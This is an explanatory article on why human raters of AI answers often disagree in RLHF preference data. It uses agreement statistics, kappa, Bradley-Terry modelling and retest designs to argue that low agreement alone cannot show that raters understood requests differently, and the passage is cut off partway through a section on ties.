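# Low rater agreement on AI answers and what it shows about how requests are understood

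## Rater agreement and the inference drawn from it

A common way to train and evaluate AI language models is to ask human raters which of two answers to the same request is better. Raters often disagree. In the best-known early projects, two raters judging the same pair of answers agreed between about 63% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One interpretation is that the raters understood the request differently, and some arguments about AI alignment start from this interpretation. Raters can also disagree for other reasons, and the agreement rate alone does not distinguish between them.

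Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and a case in their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shows the difficulty. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They are going to cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he would like tips. The models are asked to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. A second model's summary leaves her out, mentions that this is his first date, the cycling and his nerves, and asks for tips.

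Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, compare these summaries. Ana picks the one with the girl in it and Ben picks the one with the nerves. At least five things could explain that:

- The summaries are about equally good. Each drops something useful, and Ana might pick the other one tomorrow. A pair like this is a near-tie: the difference in quality is small relative to the noise in a rater's judgement.
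- Ana was careless. She skimmed the post and never noticed that this was a first date.
- They weigh qualities differently. Ana cares most about brevity and Ben about coverage, though both think the model's job was to shorten the post faithfully. The weights that a rater gives to such qualities, once the request is clear to them, make up the rater's standard.
- They read the request differently. Ana takes "summarise" to mean describing the man's situation. Ben takes it to mean writing a shorter post that the man could put up in place of the long one, nerves included. What a rater takes the request to ask for is the rater's reading.
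- They read the rating instructions differently. The researchers asked for the best summary, and Ana took "best" to mean most accurate while Ben took it to mean most likely to get the man good advice.

Only a difference in reading concerns how people understand the request. From outside, all five look the same: one vote each way.

### How raters' choices become training data

Developers use these votes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. Most of the requests came from OpenAI customers, and the raters wrote the rest. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to tune GPT-3. Then, for each request in a larger set, a rater ranked four to nine answers, which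 yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons.

From these comparisons OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer y to a request x a single score r(x, y). The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If raters split 73 to 27 on some kind of comparison, the reward model therefore tends towards a lead of about one point, whatever caused the split. In the last stage OpenAI tuned the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

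Disagreement between raters usually isn't visible in the data. Ouyang and colleagues sent most comparisons to only one contractor to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues gave each rater a shared pool that made up about 10% to 20% of the rater's questions. Agreement figures come from shared questions like these.

The raters in these projects had to interpret both the request to the AI system and the researchers' rating instructions, and discussions of agreement easily confuse the two. For the Reddit summaries, the rating instructions listed six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style). Raters were to give more weight to those higher on the list, but there were no hard rules for the trade-offs. Two raters could interpret "summarise this post" the same way and still disagree about how much more accuracy should count than purpose. Before each comparison, Stiennon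 and colleagues had raters write down their interpretation of the summaries, which they read without the post, but this left no record of how they understood the request.

In the InstructGPT instructions, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to do their best to infer what the requester intended, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. They also acknowledged that the raters had not written the customers' requests, so a rater's reading might differ from what the customer meant. Two raters can therefore agree perfectly with each other and both misunderstand the customer.

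In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had the same person write the requests and rate the answers. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. The requests were clear to them because they had written them, though the researchers mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

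Changing only the rating instructions can change the agreement rate. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers judged answers either by one overall preference or by two separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Agreement was 61.65% on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Unclear requests can't easily explain this gap of five to seven points, because changing the raters' questions doesn't change the wording of the requests. The gap also doesn't show that the raters misunderstood the overall question, since they may have understood it well but differed in how much weight they gave safety.

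### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of answer pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs, with the answers in each pair randomly labeled A and B. Both choose A on 40 pairs and both choose B on 33. Ana chooses A and Ben chooses B on 15 pairs, and Ana chooses B and Ben chooses A on 12. Their agreement rate is (40 + 33)/100, or 73%.

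Some of that agreement would occur even if neither rater had looked at the answers. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement metrics, gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Ana chose A 55 times and Ben 52 times. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.55 × 0.52 = 28.6% of pairs and B on 0.45 × 0.48 = 21.6%, so they would agree on 50.2% of pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502), or about 0.46.

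If the order of the answers is random, each side should win about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and kappa is about twice the agreement rate, minus one. A kappa of 0.6 therefore means that raters agree about 80% of the time.

Percentage agreement and kappa diverge when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 400 situations contained natural and answerable requests. They agreed on 97.75% of them, but kappa was −0.010. If the question was a plain yes or no, these figures mean that one annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six different ones, so all their agreement was on situations they both accepted. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected scores over percentages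 for all such work. For balanced pairwise choices, it matters little which measure is used, because either can be calculated from the other.

Neither measure has a natural threshold for acceptable agreement. Researchers often use a scale that runs from "poor" to "almost perfect", but James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted and cites work that finds fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks.

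### The early figures

The figures below come from the three projects best known to later writers on RLHF. The kappa column is a conversion that assumes each side wins half the time.

| Project | Who compared with whom | Agreement rate | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Raters with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
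| | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| | Held-out raters | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, dialogue | Crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

These figures come from models and answers that are now several years old, and they do not all measure the same thing. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference, which probably raised their agreement rates. The held-out raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another more than the regular team did, although only the regular team had passed a screening test.

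The 63% figure measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, not among crowdworkers. It rests on about 320 samples, and Bai and colleagues suspected that these were poorly selected, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The comparison is also between the person who wrote the request and someone who only read it. The two may have understood the request differently, or they may have disagreed about what counts as helpful, which the rating instructions had left open.

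Ouyang and colleagues compared the InstructGPT and summary figures. Agreement among the regular raters was about 73% for InstructGPT, where the requests included stories, brainstorming, questions and rewriting, and 72% for the summary project, where every request was to summarise a post. If different readings of the request caused most of the disagreement, one might expect noticeably lower agreement on the varied requests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the raters, the answers and the rating instructions also differed, and the InstructGPT raters had been free to skip the least clear requests.

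Stiennon and colleagues also found that agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it can also reveal an overlooked error or persuade one researcher to weigh different qualities the way the other does.

### From disagreement to intent alignment

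Figures like these enter arguments about alignment because RLHF uses raters to stand in for the people an AI system serves. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and an author of the summary paper, defined the relevant aim, intent alignment, as an AI system trying to do what people want it to do. When there is only one requester, the system tries to do what that person wants. The definition doesn't require the system to succeed. A system that buys apples for someone because it doesn't know they prefer oranges can still be intent aligned, provided it was trying to get what that person wanted.

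Value alignment is the wider aim that an AI system act on human values in general, beyond one person's wishes. If someone asks for an insulting limerick about a neighbour, a system that writes it is trying to do what the requester wants, but whether it should is a question about values. Two raters may disagree sharply about the limerick while agreeing completely on what the requester wanted. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for alignment with the user's intentions, but described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values".

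The inference from rater disagreement to intent alignment runs as follows:

1. Two raters who compare the same answers to the same request often choose differently.
2. Therefore, people often understand the same request differently.
3. Therefore, a request often fails to settle what the requester wants, and an AI system that tries to do what the requester wants has no reliable target.

This section is about the step from statement 1 to statement 2. Statement 1 is well supported. The step from 2 to 3 has its own problems (for example, a system can ask the requester what they meant), but that step matters only if 2 has been established.

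If Ana and Ben read a request differently, they will often prefer different answers. This makes the first step, inferring different readings from different preferences, seem plausible. But to justify that inference, we need to know how often near-ties, carelessness, standards and rating instructions cause raters to disagree.

### The inference in use

People do make this inference in practice. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide for buyers from a supplier of labelling software, says that a kappa below 0.6 indicates "inconsistent task interpretation". On balanced pairs, that means anything under 80% agreement, so every row of the table above would fall below the threshold. The guide is cited here only as an example of the inference. By "task" it probably means the rating instructions, since it goes on to discuss rubrics and task guidelines. A reader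 who takes the word to mean the request therefore makes a second mistake, on top of inferring inconsistent interpretation from low agreement.

Low agreement can also result from comparing answers of similar quality. In the same guide, Label Studio tells buyers that agreement is high when one answer is clearly better, that the hard cases are those near the threshold, and that a useful data set needs plenty of them. A vendor who follows this advice will deliver lower agreement even if raters' interpretations don't change. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long AI answers, reports that expert raters agreed less when the compared systems were close in quality, and substantially more on three systems that clearly differed in quality.

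A more careful example comes from research on search engines, where annotators judge whether a text is relevant to a query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) discusses the query "is cdg airport in main paris", on which Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.08. One annotator required a text to at least mention where the airport is in relation to Paris. The study attributes low agreement on general queries like this to different interpretations of the information need, which is close to saying that the annotators read the query differently.

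This is better evidence than a low kappa alone because it draws on what an annotator required of a text, but it still leaves room for doubt. An annotator who insists on the airport's position may think the searcher wants to know where it is, or may agree that the searcher wants a yes or no but apply a stricter standard of relevance. The study allows for both and acknowledges that it cannot fully isolate the factors. It also found that more specific queries generally had lower agreement, with law and medicine among the harder domains. If vague wording were the main cause of disagreement, specific queries should have had higher agreement.

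The methodological literature attributes rater disagreement to several causes. James lists ambiguity in the material, inconsistent criteria and effects of the interface as sources of disagreement, and discusses fatigue, pay and time pressure as influences on what annotators do. Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, and signal, which comes from the beliefs and experience that annotators bring to a subjective question. The guidelines here are the researchers' instructions, and neither category is specific to different readings of a request.

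High agreement doesn't prove shared understanding either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that classified television programmes by violence, with rules designed to make annotators agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. James argues more generally that agreement shows consistency, and annotators can be consistent about the wrong thing.

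*Diverging Preferences* (2024) comes closest to a direct inventory of why raters disagree about AI answers. It manually sorts disagreements from two preference data sets by cause. Some came from differences of taste, especially in creative writing, some from disagreement over which of two refusals was better, and some from errors that certain raters missed or took less seriously than others did. Others were over complexity, where one answer suits an expert and the other a beginner. A rater who prefers the simpler answer may have concluded that the requester was a beginner, which is a reading of the request, or may like simple explanations whoever is asking, which is a standard for judging answers. The vote is the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask the rater to tell them apart.

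## How different causes produce the same agreement figure

A small model of how a rater chooses makes the five explanations for Ana's and Ben's split vote easier to compare. With suitable numbers, a difference in reading, a difference in standards, random noise and ties can each give an agreement rate of about 73%. That is close to the rates Ouyang and colleagues found among InstructGPT's regular raters and Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries.

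### A model of a single choice

Suppose that a rater compares two answers in three steps. The rater reads the request and decides what it asks for. They then score each answer by how well it does that, using their own standard. Finally they choose the answer with the higher score, though not with perfect reliability, because inattention or a passing mood sometimes tips the choice the other way. If the rater's scores are Q(A) and Q(B), the probability of choosing A is

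P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(Q(A) − Q(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, the function behind OpenAI's reward models. Those models linked everyone's votes to a single set of scores, but in this model each rater has their own set. A gap of 1.66 points gives an 84% chance of choosing A, and a gap of five points gives more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score changes none of the predictions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that votes cannot determine the scores themselves without some further constraint.

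The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of his examples was a person judging which of two handwriting samples is better. Each sample produces a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the sample that produces the stronger reaction. Thurstone's law does not depend on whether the reaction is psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. He assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution, which gives nearly the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question, but Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues consider it a reasonable hypothesis in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023).

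The five explanations affect different parts of the model. In a near-tie, the gap between the two answers' scores is close to zero. A careless rater adds noise, which has the same effect on the vote as a smaller gap. A rater who picks the better answer 84% of the time may be careful and comparing fairly similar answers, or careless and comparing very different ones. Reading the request differently or applying a different standard changes the scores and can reverse which answer scores higher. A rater who misunderstands the rating instructions uses different weights, which has the same effect in the model as applying a different standard.

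### Four ways to reach 73%

Suppose that two raters judge the same pair independently, and each chooses A with probability p. Both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement rate is therefore

p² + (1 − p)²

This is never below 50%, which is its value at p = 0.5. At p = 0.84 it is 0.7056 + 0.0256, or 73.1%. Here are four groups of raters with that agreement rate, or very nearly:

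- Noisy choices. Everyone reads the request the same way and applies the same standard. One answer in each pair is better, and each rater picks it 84% of the time. Agreement is 73.1%.
- A second reading. There is no noise. For each post, 84% of raters take "summarise" to mean describing the man's situation, and 16% take it to mean writing a shorter post for him to put up. This always reverses the choice. A rater picked at random has an 84% chance of siding with the majority, so agreement is again 73.1%.
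- Ties. Everyone shares one reading and one standard. On 46% of pairs one answer is clearly better and all raters choose it. On the other 54% the answers are exactly equal, each rater flips a coin, and two raters agree half the time. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, or 73%.
- A second standard. There is no noise, and everyone takes "summarise" to mean the same thing. But 84% of raters care most about accuracy and 16% care most about brevity, and this always reverses the choice. Agreement is 73.1%.

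All four groups have 73% agreement and a kappa of about 0.46, so correcting for chance doesn't distinguish them. Raters understood the requests differently in only one of the groups, so the agreement figure alone isn't enough to identify that as the cause.

If the same 16% of raters always formed the minority, any two raters would agree on everything or on nothing, and researchers would soon notice. The agreement figure would be the same if different raters formed the minority on each request, which is more realistic and much harder to spot.

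Real data probably mix these causes. Suppose that a share m of raters read the request in a second way that always reverses which answer is better, and that each rater picks the better answer under their own reading with probability p. Agreement is then ½ + ½(2p − 1)²(1 − 2m)². With p = 0.9 and m = 0.075, agreement is again 73%, although only about one rater in 13 reads the request differently.

### Why more votes don't settle the cause

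Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if votes are anonymous and raters have to choose one side, a researcher cannot tell these groups apart from the votes on any single pair of answers. This holds even with thousands of votes and a more detailed summary than the agreement rate.

Three quantities describe how raters judge each pair of answers, A and B. The first is the overall balance of opinion between them. The second is persistent disagreement, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much raters' average choices differ after removing each rater's own randomness. The third is the share of votes that would have been ties, refusals or abstentions if the interface had allowed them. If raters with no preference pick A or B with equal probability, the forced votes reveal only the balance of opinion.

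If the votes on a pair split 50–50, every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or all of them may think the answers are equal. If the votes split 84–16, hidden ties could make up between 0 and 32% of the responses. At the upper end, 68% of responses are real preferences for A, and the ties, split at random, add 16 points to each side. Persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.54, and the upper limit falls as the share of ties rises. Saravanan and colleagues also show that any test to distinguish two such explanations has an error rate of at least 50% under one of them, however many votes it uses.

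Their paper appeared at a workshop, and they checked the results only on simulated data. The results are mathematical, so their relevance depends mainly on whether the assumptions fit real raters. Assuming a fair coin is generous, because an unfair coin would also obscure the balance of opinion. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They find that without information about which rater gave which vote, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover how much preferences vary between raters, even with unlimited data.

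Dumoulin and colleagues simulate two raters who compare cups of coffee at different temperatures. One loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee. For each comparison, the computer picks one of the two raters at random and doesn't record which. For many pairs of temperatures, the votes split near 50–50, as they would if neither rater cared, although both have strong preferences. A model trained on the votes as if they came from one person learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

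In the coffee simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without knowing who had cast which vote, by fitting a model that allowed for two raters. Patterns across many pairs can therefore reveal information that the votes on a single pair don't provide, if the researcher guesses the right structure. The method failed in a larger experiment with language models, where one simulated rater preferred short sentences and the other long ones.

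### Different readings behind high agreement

A second reading of the request often won't reverse the rater's choice, although it has in every example so far. Suppose both summaries of the Reddit post describe the man's situation correctly, except that one gets his age wrong. A rater who wants a description and a rater who wants a replacement post will probably both choose the accurate one.

Let a share m of raters hold the second reading, and let r be the share of pairs on which it reverses the choice. Two raters hold different readings with probability 2m(1 − m), and without noise they disagree only when they hold different readings and the pair is one of those that the second reading reverses. Agreement is therefore

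1 − 2m(1 − m)r

Setting m = 0.16 and r = 1 gives the earlier case of a second reading, with 73% agreement. Agreement is also 73% with m = 0.3 and r = 0.64, and with m = 0.5 and r = 0.54, where the raters are evenly divided over what the request means. With m = 0.5 and r = 0, agreement is 100% even though half the raters read the request differently from the other half.

An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how many raters read a request differently. Whether agreement is 73% or 100%, the share of raters with the less common reading may be anywhere from none to half. The value of r also depends on which answers the raters compare. If developers replace the model that writes the answers, r can change, and agreement with it, even though every rater still reads the request as before.

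In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found cases where annotators gave the same answer but had read the material differently. The annotators worked with short texts, not requests to an AI system. They judged whether a statement was true, false or possibly either, given a text, and then explained their choice. In one text, someone complains of being sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the statement to judge was "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator marked it false because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another marked it false because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Only the first annotator took the text and the statement to be about the same season.

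Jiang and colleagues counted 16 instances of this kind, in about 13% of their 122 items. They had selected 110 of those items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the share might be quite different for ordinary texts. A follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), calculated kappa for annotators' types of reasoning only on items where they had chosen the same label. It also compared the labels of annotators who had reasoned the same way, and found that they usually matched. Reasoning varied more than labels did.

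### Measurements that separate the causes

Other measurements can distinguish cases with the same agreement rate. The table gives the predictions for the four original groups and for the group in which half the raters hold a second reading that matters on 54% of pairs.

| Case | Agreement between raters | Retest agreement | Votes on a pair, with many raters | Pairs that raters would call equal | Readings of the request |
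|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | 73% | 73% | 84–16 on every pair | None | All the same |
| Second reading, held by 16% | 73% | 100% | 84–16 on every pair | None | Split 84–16 |
| Ties | 73% | 73% | Unanimous on 46%, 50–50 on 54% | 54% | All the same |
| Second standard, held by 16% | 73% | 100% | 84–16 on every pair | None | All the same |
| Second reading, held by 50% | 73% | 100% | Unanimous on 46%, 50–50 on 54% | None | Split 50–50 |

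Retest agreement is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. If disagreement comes from noise or coin flips, raters disagree with their own earlier choices as often as with each other. Each rater makes the same choice every time if the disagreement comes from stable readings or standards and there is no noise.

Most real retest rates fall in between, and Saravanan and colleagues show how to interpret them. For any pair, they subtract the rate at which raters disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with one another, and prove that the difference is exactly half the persistent disagreement. In the earlier mixed case, raters follow their own reading 90% of the time and 7.5% of them hold a second reading. Two raters disagree on 27% of pairs and a single rater disagrees with their earlier choice on 18%, so stable differences between raters account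 for the remaining nine percentage points.

Those nine points may not come from different readings of the request. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may reflect raters' lasting values, different rubrics, or hidden differences in how raters interpret the task. Retesting can't show whether raters read the request differently or judged the answers by different standards, because they would tend to repeat their choices in both cases. Only the last column of the table distinguishes the two.

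To fill in that column, researchers have to measure directly how raters interpret the request. They can ask raters to write down what they think the requester wanted before showing them the answers, or give every rater the same stated interpretation and see whether agreement rises, as some experiments do. Raters who are asked for their interpretation may have trouble putting it into words, and the question may make them think harder about the request than they otherwise would.

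Ties are easier to find, because researchers can let raters say that the answers are equal. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, an option to abstain directly reveals the share of hidden non-preferences. But that share includes refusals and answers the rater can't compare, as well as ties. A rater may also abstain because they can't work out what the requester wanted, in which case the abstention does come from the request.

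Telling these causes apart takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous votes for each pair of answers, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and up to 64 votes with an option to abstain. They tested whether a program could identify which pairs had mostly noise, which had stable disagreement and which had hidden ties. It could do so reliably only when it had both the repeated judgements and the votes with an option to abstain. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons had a single vote. A project of that kind can collect repeated judgements on a sample of pairs and estimate the average amount of stable disagreement, but it can't identify which pairs have it.

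### Problems with retesting

The retest column assumes that a rater keeps the same reading. Suppose instead that each rater has a 16% chance of choosing the second reading of an ambiguous request each time they rate. Retest agreement is then 73%, the same as for noisy choices, although every change of mind comes from the wording of the request. Low retest agreement therefore doesn't rule out different readings as the cause.

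Memory causes the opposite error. The calculation assumes that a rater's two judgements are independent once their stable views are accounted for, but someone who remembers the first choice may repeat it. If raters who choose noisily repeat half their earlier choices from memory, retest agreement rises from 73% to 87%, and the researcher will mistake noise for stable differences between raters.

Waiting longer before the second judgement reduces this problem. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. Of these, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval between judgements, and most of the others had repeated items within the same session. Two studies that compared intervals found that consistency fell as the interval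 grew. Abercrombie and colleagues used a two-week interval in their own experiment. However, people can change their views during a long wait.

They also proposed a two-by-two matrix for diagnosing disagreement. When annotators disagree with each other but each repeat their own ratings, the matrix attributes the disagreement to differing perspectives. When they disagree with each other and also change their own ratings, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. If some annotators consistently understood a request differently from the others, the matrix would count this as a difference in perspective, even if better wording of the request would have removed it.

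To test the matrix, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers twice label 50 items from each of four tasks. Two postdoctoral researchers then marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These marks did not explain the agreement rates, and Abercrombie's team concluded that the experiment had failed to validate their theory. The matrix may be wrong, or the marks may have been too unreliable to test it, since agreement between the two postdoctoral researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. A study with more annotators could also turn out differently.

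### What the model leaves out

The model treats raters as independent, but real raters often share training and written guidelines, and sometimes bad habits. If everyone tends to pick the longer answer, agreement rises without anyone understanding the request better.

The noisy case also uses one value of p for all pairs, although some comparisons are much harder than others. Suppose that raters always pick the better answer on half the pairs and do so 68% of the time on the rest. The average is still 84%, but agreement is 78% instead of 73%. A researcher therefore can't calculate the average rater's reliability from the agreement rate alone.

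Assuming that undecided raters flip a coin is another simplification, since they may just take the first answer. If they do, and all of them see the answers in the same order, they will agree on every tie, and will do so again on a retest. If the order varies at random for each rater and each showing, they will agree on about half of the ties.

Finally, the formula p² + (1 − p)² applies to two raters from the same population. If one group chooses A with probability p and another with probability q, agreement between the groups is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which can fall below 50%. Bai and colleagues compared two groups, crowdworkers and researchers, in their dialogue project.

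These simplifications don't change the conclusion that an agreement figure alone can't show how raters understood a request. The four groups are only meant to show that different causes can produce the same figure, and a more realistic model offers more ways to produce it. The simplifications matter more for retesting, where the conclusion depends on raters' views staying stable and their judgements being independent.

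### Whether the list of causes is complete

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and sort the sources of annotator disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include ambiguous language, poor-quality text and not knowing enough to judge. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the rating scale and the interface. Annotator factors include personality, moral values, demographic background and inconsistent behaviour. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation, roughly the two kinds that retesting separates. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting stable biases and ambiguous guidelines as systematic and momentary inattention and fatigue as random.

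Four of the five explanations for Ana's and Ben's votes fit this scheme. A second reading can come from ambiguous language in the request, misunderstood rating instructions are a task factor, and standards and carelessness are annotator factors. Near-ties fit less well, probably because much of the surveyed work asks people to label one text at a time rather than compare two.

Differences in knowledge are another cause, which the survey includes but the list of five does not. Ana and Ben may both think that the requester wants a correct answer, and both may put accuracy first, but only Ben knows that one of the answers contains a false claim. His knowledge changes his scores, and he would choose the same way next week, so a retest would not distinguish this disagreement from a difference in how they read the request or what standard they apply. The interface is also a cause, because the order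 of the answers can push a rater towards one of them. The model represents this effect as a small amount added to one side of the gap.

Demographic background doesn't need to be a separate factor in the model, because it can act through raters' readings, standards or knowledge. Xu and Jurgens also warn that its effect depends on the task and that group membership doesn't uniformly predict an individual's choices.

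Other recent taxonomies differ on where ambiguity belongs. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a framework by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that separates ambiguous tasks from ambiguous inputs. A task is ambiguous if, for example, the guidelines don't say whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." is a place or an organisation, and an input is ambiguous if annotators can't tell whether a slur is hateful without knowing who wrote it. For AI answers, the task corresponds to the rating instructions and the input to the request. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines ambiguity as a lack of information in the annotation instructions and recommends improving them, which would do little for a request that a customer had worded unclearly.

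Even if the list of causes were complete, some disagreements might have more than one. Xu and Jurgens note that the factors interact and that annotators can't always be separated cleanly from the task and the data. Suppose someone asks an AI system to "explain how a virus spreads", and the programmers among the raters think of computers while everyone else thinks of disease. Either rewording the request or hiring no programmers would remove the disagreement, so it is unclear how much of it to attribute to the request and how much to the raters.

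## Pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, two raters may choose different ones even if they understand the request the same way and judge the answers by the same standard. If they have to pick one, they can't report that the answers seemed about equal. Researchers can look for near-ties by letting raters mark a tie, or by checking whether raters agree more when one answer is clearly better.

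### Why a forced choice lowers agreement

In the earlier model of a single choice, two raters who each pick the better answer with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½ + ½(2p − 1)². The table applies this formula to two raters who see the same gap.

| Gap in points | Each rater picks the better answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
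| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Small differences in quality add very little to agreement, because the formula squares each rater's advantage over a coin flip. When two answers differ by half a point in quality, each rater picks the better one 62% of the time, but two raters agree only 53% of the time.

In this example, all raters interpret the request the same way and apply the same standard. A data set with equal numbers of pairs at quality gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 points would still have an agreement rate of about 73%, similar to that of InstructGPT's regular raters.

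### How the treatment of ties changes the figure

Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is clearly better and both choose it. In the other 40, the answers are nearly equal. If Ana and Ben have to choose, they agree on about half of those 40, so their overall agreement rate is about 80%.

Now suppose the two raters can also call a tie. On each nearly equal pair, each rater calls a tie half the time and otherwise picks a side at random. On average, both call a tie on 10 of the 40 pairs, only one does on 20, and they pick the same side on five and opposite sides on five. The agreement rate then depends on how the researcher treats ties. The last column gives the agreement rate for two raters who choose at random among the available options.

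| Rule | What counts as agreement | Ana and Ben | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters can't call a tie | Same side | 80% | 50% |
| Ties count as a third verdict | Same side, or both call a tie | 75% | 33% |
| Researcher drops comparisons with a tie | Same side | 93% (65 of 70) | 50% |
| Only opposite choices count as disagreement | Anything except opposite sides | 95% | 78% |

Offering a tie option lowers agreement from 80% to 75% here, but it can also raise agreement. If both raters called a tie on every nearly equal pair, they would agree on all 100 pairs. If Ana always called a tie on those pairs and Ben never did, they would agree on 60, and a researcher who dropped every pair that either rater called a tie would report 100% agreement.

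*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on evaluating chat models, defines agreement as the probability that two randomly selected judges agree on a randomly selected question. Under the paper's method, researchers can calculate this with or without tie votes. For its MT-Bench test, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models to 80 questions. Agreement figures from different projects are hard to compare unless they treat ties the same way.

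### Agreement of 44% or 90% from the same rankings

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The study tested a system in which AI agents debate and then write a research proposal. For each of ten topics they knew well, two researchers in natural language processing each ranked four proposals, one from this system and three from other systems. They ranked the proposals separately for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and could give ties. Ma and colleagues converted the rankings into comparisons between their own system and each of the other three, which gave 150 comparisons across the ten topics and five qualities.

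The two researchers agreed exactly on 66 of these comparisons (44%), either preferring the same proposal or ranking the two as equal. On another 69 (46%), one ranked the proposals as equal and the other had a preference. They preferred opposite proposals on only 15 (10%). Ma and colleagues count every outcome except opposite preferences as non-contradiction, so the non-contradiction rate was 90%.

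Annotators can easily have a low rate of contradiction, because someone who calls every comparison a tie never contradicts anyone. One of the two annotators called 30% to 83% of comparisons ties, depending on which quality was being judged, while the other called at most 17% ties. On clarity, they gave the same answer for 20% of comparisons and never chose opposite proposals.

Dropping the ties gives a third agreement figure, between 73% and 81%. It is a range because some of the 66 exact agreements may have been shared ties, up to about 25 given the second annotator's tie rate. Both annotators therefore had a preference on between 56 and 81 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, they would have contradicted each other on roughly 28 to 40 of these instead of 15.

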